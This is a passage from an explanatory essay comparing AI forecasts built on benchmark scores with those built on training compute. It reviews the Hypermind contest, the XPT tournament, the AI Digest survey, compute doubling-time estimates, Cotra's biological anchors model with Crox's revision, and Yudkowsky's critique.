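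The result also depends on the choice of models and benchmark. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the minimum compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Over the same period, the gain from shared methods was 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro and 11-fold on MATH Level 5.

### Where compute got the order wrong

OpenAI's o1, its first reasoning model, scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4o, released earlier in 2024, scored 48 percent. At Denain's rate of 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a 29-point gain would take about 260 times as much. The improvement came from reasoning instead. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but outsiders think o1 needed little more than GPT-4o.

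GPT-5 is a clearer case. It is about a year of progress ahead of GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, but a September 2025 Epoch AI analysis, listed in *AI software progress*, concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute. OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and had applied it to a smaller model.

Effective compute would put the models back in the right order by crediting GPT-5 with better methods. But the evidence for those better methods is GPT-5's higher scores, so the correction can only explain the scores after the fact, not predict them. Neither case much weakens a trend over decades, in which compute grows by many orders of magnitude, but they do show that the largest training run no longer reliably produces the best model of the year.

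Part of the problem may be that the usual count leaves out too much. Pimpale and colleagues, for example, counted only the first stage of training, not post-training or the compute a model uses while answering. Distillation, in which a large model helps train a small one, raises the question of whether to count the large model's compute too. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3 percent of its training compute, but it couldn't have been made without BERT. A broader count would probably make o1 and GPT-5 look less surprising, but it would be harder to make because developers publish very little about post-training compute.

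### Estimating what developers don't publish

Most leading developers no longer publish even the narrower figure. By March 2025, according to Pimpale and colleagues, the training FLOP of most frontier models was no longer public. Developers of open-weight models often still publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data, from which anyone can estimate compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

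The 6 is the same 2 × 3 as in OpenAI's count for AlexNet.

Outsiders have to estimate a closed model's training compute from leaks or from guesses about the hardware and training time. According to a 2023 press report, PaLM 2, Google's successor to PaLM, had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Finnveden used that figure but also considered values from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, a 3.6-fold range, and the model's benchmark results couldn't show which end was closer to the truth.

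At 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, overestimating a model's compute by a factor of three raises its expected score on GPQA Diamond by less than 6 points. But the same error could easily reverse the order of two models from the same year when they are ranked by compute, so Epoch AI's ranking of GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 is somewhat uncertain.

Models with no compute estimate are a more serious problem than models with inaccurate estimates, because they are often the best models. Denain's trends leave out o1 and many other top performers for this reason. A regression on the remaining models can make compute look like a better predictor than it is. Forecasters could use Ruan and colleagues' conversion to infer the missing compute from benchmark scores, but they couldn't then use those figures to test whether compute predicts scores. When Pimpale and colleagues made their own forecasts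 for AI agents, they gave up on compute and used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings.

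## Forecasting records: predictions built on scores and on compute

Since 2021, forecasters have publicly predicted benchmark scores for fixed dates, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known compute forecasts, made from 2018 to 2022, are now also old enough to check.

### Four years of expected progress in one

In August 2021, Steinhardt opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU; MATH, a set of competition math problems that are not multiple choice; an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which uses small images altered to fool the program; and Something Something v2, which tests whether a program can identify what is happening in short videos.

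| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9 percent, and contestants expected just over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt had found that forecast surprisingly optimistic, but a model reached that level in the first year. On both MATH and MMLU, the actual score was far out in the tail of the contestants' combined distribution, so they were also much too confident.

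The size of the miss on MATH was partly due to chance. The score of 50.3 percent came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google published it on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been slightly too high. Ott and colleagues found jumps like Minerva's in about a fifth of their curves.

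Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, which made some forecasts look more confident than the contestants were. That limit can't explain the whole error, because Steinhardt also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026 without it. The group gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the score would still be below 50.3 percent.

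Low scores seem to have led people to overestimate how far away success was. When Steinhardt's team released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But low scores on other tests had already risen quickly. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. The results were 69.6 percent on MATH, slightly below his median forecast, and 86.4 percent on MMLU, somewhat above his median for that benchmark. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's contestants were close on MATH but far too low on MMLU for the second year running.

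Steinhardt had listed possible causes of improvement and estimated how many points each might add. For MMLU he expected general improvements in language models to matter most, and the gain did come mainly from larger models with more training. One of the better score forecasts therefore relied partly on expected growth in compute. The contest rules also affected how accurate his MATH forecast looked, because they excluded the training data used by a technique that would have added about 10 points.

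### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were 80 superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, and 89 experts on subjects related to existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to four AI results that came about:

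| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four failures depend on how fast language models improved, so they are not independent. Still, both groups underestimated that pace, and superforecasters did so by more. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and carbon capture to be far more widespread, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

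Some of the superforecasters' early answers were out of date when they gave them. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55 percent, though Minerva had just reached 50 percent. They later raised their forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and even the median of their forecasts showed no clear advantage over it. This result gives only limited support for extrapolating benchmark scores. The questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly.

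The tournament's organizers also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

### Good forecasts, one year ahead

Score forecasts for 2025 were much better. Around the start of that year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

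| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced math) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. The result of 1.13 covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks, so it matches the forecast a little less exactly than it appears to.

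The forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Others thought the test was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. To forecast scores, people have to predict what companies will choose to report as well as what their models can do.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7 points too high. OpenAI later found so many faulty problems in the benchmark that a model without inside knowledge couldn't have reached that score.

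The survey's largest error was on revenue. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Even tripling the true figure, about $6.4 billion, would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

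These respondents followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half forecast the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it later. People can therefore agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when machines will reach that point. Cotra came third, although her long-range forecast used compute.

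A year is also a relatively easy period to forecast. The starting scores for two of the benchmarks include OpenAI's then-new o3. Without o3, those scores would have been 55 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 2 percent on FrontierMath, so a single model had just added 22 points to the FrontierMath record. A forecaster may have to allow for one or two such jumps over one year, but there could be many over ten.

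### The trend that was too steep

Compute forecasters had their own trouble with trends. Sevilla and colleagues found in 2022 that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, not every 3.4 months as Amodei and Hernandez had estimated. For a separate group of unusually large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, they estimated a doubling time of 9.9 months. The differences add up quickly:

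| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| 9.9 months | 2.3 times | about 67 times |

Someone who extended the 2018 trend for five years would have predicted about 200 times as much compute as someone who assumed a six-month doubling time. Later growth has been much closer to the six-month figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimate of fivefold growth a year implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months.

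Amodei and Hernandez drew one line through only 15 systems. According to Sevilla and colleagues, who had 123, the very large models began 10 to 100 times above the older compute trend. A single line from ordinary systems in 2012 to exceptionally large ones in 2017 therefore rises faster than either group did. Alex Lyzhov found that compute took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues admit that they chose the large-scale models by intuition and that the data could be read in other ways.

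Compute has an exact unit, but the slope of its trend still depends on which models a researcher includes. Score trends depend in a similar way on the choice of benchmarks. The compute trend was simpler to fix, though, because researchers could correct it with more data on past systems, without writing a new test.

### The warning that growth could not last

Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated what training runs would cost if the 3.4-month trend continued. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has the same title as OpenAI's, *AI and Compute*. At Google's cloud prices, a petaflop/s-day cost about $450, so training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million. At that price, the cost of the largest run would first exceed that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, and US GDP in June 2026.

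Even if the price of compute halved every two years, the cost of a single training run would still pass US GDP by May 2027. Chips would run short sooner, because by the end of 2025 one run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. It had already broken by 2020, when GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days and the trend line was at 20,000.

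They were right about the rate but less accurate about what would follow. They expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms and on tailoring models to particular uses than on much larger training runs. They also warned that coordinating thousands of chips might become the main obstacle to larger models. But GPT-4, released 33 months after GPT-3, used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP by outside estimates. That is roughly 95 times as much compute as GPT-3, or a doubling about every five months. Companies had found the money and solved the engineering problems needed to keep compute growing exponentially, though more slowly than before.

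Newer compute forecasts cover many models as well as the largest. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In principle, checking this requires only counting models, though the count will rest partly on outside estimates of their compute.

### The same forecasters on training costs

The XPT could provide a direct comparison, because its participants predicted training costs as well as benchmark scores. They estimated the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 summary doesn't include results for this question, so there is no official result to compare with those for the benchmarks.

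In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports median forecasts for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI estimates that the most expensive run had already cost about $60 million by 2023, so the superforecasters' figure was too low more than a year before the deadline. Epoch AI later put the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, at about $400 million, more than eleven times the superforecasters' median.

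Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025. That is 2.5 times the $400 million figure, but still a much smaller error. The comparison is inexact because her deadline was later and analysts price training runs differently. She had also become less confident in the $1 billion figure by 2022.

The superforecasters therefore underestimated both benchmark scores and spending on compute. Using compute as the measure didn't make their forecasts accurate, because they expected its growth to slow sharply. Their forecasts implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years from 2024 to 2050, while Cotra expected it to double every 2.5 years.

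Hadshar collects the teams' written reasons for their forecasts. Several teams noted that the largest runs had cost about $10 million for some years. Others expected a shortage of training data, tighter budgets at technology companies, or savings from cheaper chips. One team pointed out that the old trend implied a run costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, and concluded that costs were flattening. The 3.4-month trend may also have misled forecasters by making ordinary growth look like a stall.

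Small differences in these inputs have large effects on a long forecast. Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2050 with her own inputs and about 2090 with the superforecasters' medians. The superforecasters would probably have considered even 2090 too early. Their inputs imply about a 35 percent chance by 2070, but they gave 3.75 percent when asked directly.

### What Cotra's model got wrong

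Cotra's method compares two quantities that change over time:

affordable compute = spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar

required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

Ajeya Cotra's model estimates the probability that enough compute to train transformative AI will be affordable by a given year. To estimate how much compute would have been required in 2020, she averaged six hypotheses, weighted by how plausible she found them. The lowest, with a median of about 10^28 FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The highest, at about 10^41, was based on the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports the resulting probability of transformative AI as 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

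Those dates have not been refuted, since 2052 is far off and the world economy is not yet growing ten times faster. They look late because the inputs grew faster than Cotra assumed. In 2025, John Crox used Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020 to review Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten applied the results to Cotra's forecast in 2026. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected.

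Part of that gap came from physical compute and part from efficiency. Cotra and Davidson assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, which leaves growth of about 2.8 times a year for physical compute. The two middle rows below change only the efficiency figure (the inputs are rounded, so the products are approximate):

| | Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Effective compute, five years |
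|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 600 |
| With efficiency as measured on ImageNet | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2,200 |
| With Crox's figure for efficiency | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 40,000 |
| Crox's figures throughout | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 140,000 |

After five years, Cotra's forecast for physical compute was too low by a factor of about 4, and her forecast for efficiency by a factor of about 65. On compute, she came close on spending and chip prices, and missed mainly that developers would also train for longer. She did well on the quantities that anyone could count in FLOP and dollars, but made her largest error on efficiency, which researchers have to measure with benchmarks.

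### How distrust of benchmarks made the error larger

Cotra's main evidence on efficiency was Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet, which implied that required compute halved every 16 months. She also used a summary of an older study of six fields, where the halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. For her model, she chose longer halving times of two to three and a half years.

She gave several reasons, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. Both studies covered narrow problems with "simple, well-defined benchmarks that large groups of researchers could directly optimize". No one had built transformative AI, so researchers couldn't optimize for it directly. Progress toward it would have to come through better image classifiers or language models. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

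The first reason is a version of the complaint that developers train for the test. The concern was sensible, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that training for a test can look like better methods. But it pushed Cotra's estimate in the wrong direction. Without the adjustment, she would have had an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year, and her model would have predicted nearly four times as much effective compute after five years.

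That would still have been far too little. On a logarithmic scale of yearly growth rates, her adjustment accounts for roughly 30 percent of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and her reliance on ImageNet accounts for the rest. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy target because researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute, while the most advanced models left much more room for improvement. So Cotra trusted one benchmark too much as a guide to other tasks, and her adjustment corrected for a different problem.

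Her model also limited the total improvement in efficiency. For the lowest of the six hypotheses, the limit was a factor of 100 between 2020 and 2100. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would reach that limit in a little over four years.

Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. A reader who writes as Nostalgebraist remarked that the efficiency forecast came from a single paper on image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety group Apollo Research, predicted faster algorithmic progress and objected that Cotra had entered such quantities as fixed values. Treating them as uncertain would have widened the range of dates. With fixed values, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

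Crox's figure of 3.0 is also uncertain because estimates of efficiency vary widely. If the true figure were 10, effective compute would have grown about 36 times a year, and Cotra's forecast would look even less accurate.

### Why the corrected model gives 2030

With Crox's changes, Davidson's model predicts full automation of the economy around 2030 instead of around 2040. Alexander presents this as the result of replacing the growth rates. That account makes the case for compute models look very strong, because it implies that correcting one or two numbers would have given today's consensus.

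In Crox's calculation, the new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Because the distance in effective compute between automating 1 percent of tasks and automating all of them is fixed in the model, this estimate lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together, the two changes gave late 2028 in the central scenario, and an average of about 2030 once Crox allowed for faster and slower scenarios.

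The 2.5 percent figure is a judgment. Crox supported it with results from METR's tests, including RE-Bench, on which AI systems of the time did about as well as human researchers given four hours. The forecasting model relied on benchmarks for evidence of what current systems could do. A forecaster in 2020 had no such results.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs shows almost nothing about the amount the other needs. He also argued that developers would probably reach human-level AI by a method nobody yet knew, so nobody could predict when by estimating how much computation current methods would need.

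He pointed to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level machines between 2010 and 2020. He also cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always place strong AI about 30 years away. Cotra's median was 30 years from the date of her report. Neither comparison shows that her reasoning was wrong. If human-level machines arrive around 2030, Moravec will have been only 10 to 20 years early, a respectable result for a forecast made four decades ahead.

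In her report, Cotra considered that developers might find an unknown method. She argued that if they could afford to train a transformative model by brute force, someone would probably have done so or found a cheaper way, which would make her date something like an upper limit. But she thought that other simplifications, such as leaving out the time needed to gather data and test a system, might make the date too early, so she treated 2050 as a central estimate.

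Alexander thinks the new paradigm hasn't arrived. Developers still train large neural networks with ever more compute, and capabilities have risen fairly smoothly. He regards the reasoning models of 2024 as a bend in the trend, too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky expected. That judgment depends partly on how one defines a new paradigm, since the shift toward post-training that put GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.5 is the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about, though on a smaller scale.

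Yudkowsky also suspected that the exact design of GPT-3, scaled up and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Later models went far beyond GPT-4, but their developers had changed the training methods, so no one has tested this prediction.

He was more successful on the date. He had reasoned that AI would come sooner than Cotra's median, either because current methods would succeed quickly or because the many people looking for better ones would find them. So far the first has happened. But he gave few numbers. The clearest was an even bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan, which he didn't mean entirely seriously. Cotra's forecast was specific enough for others to find the faulty input and replace it.
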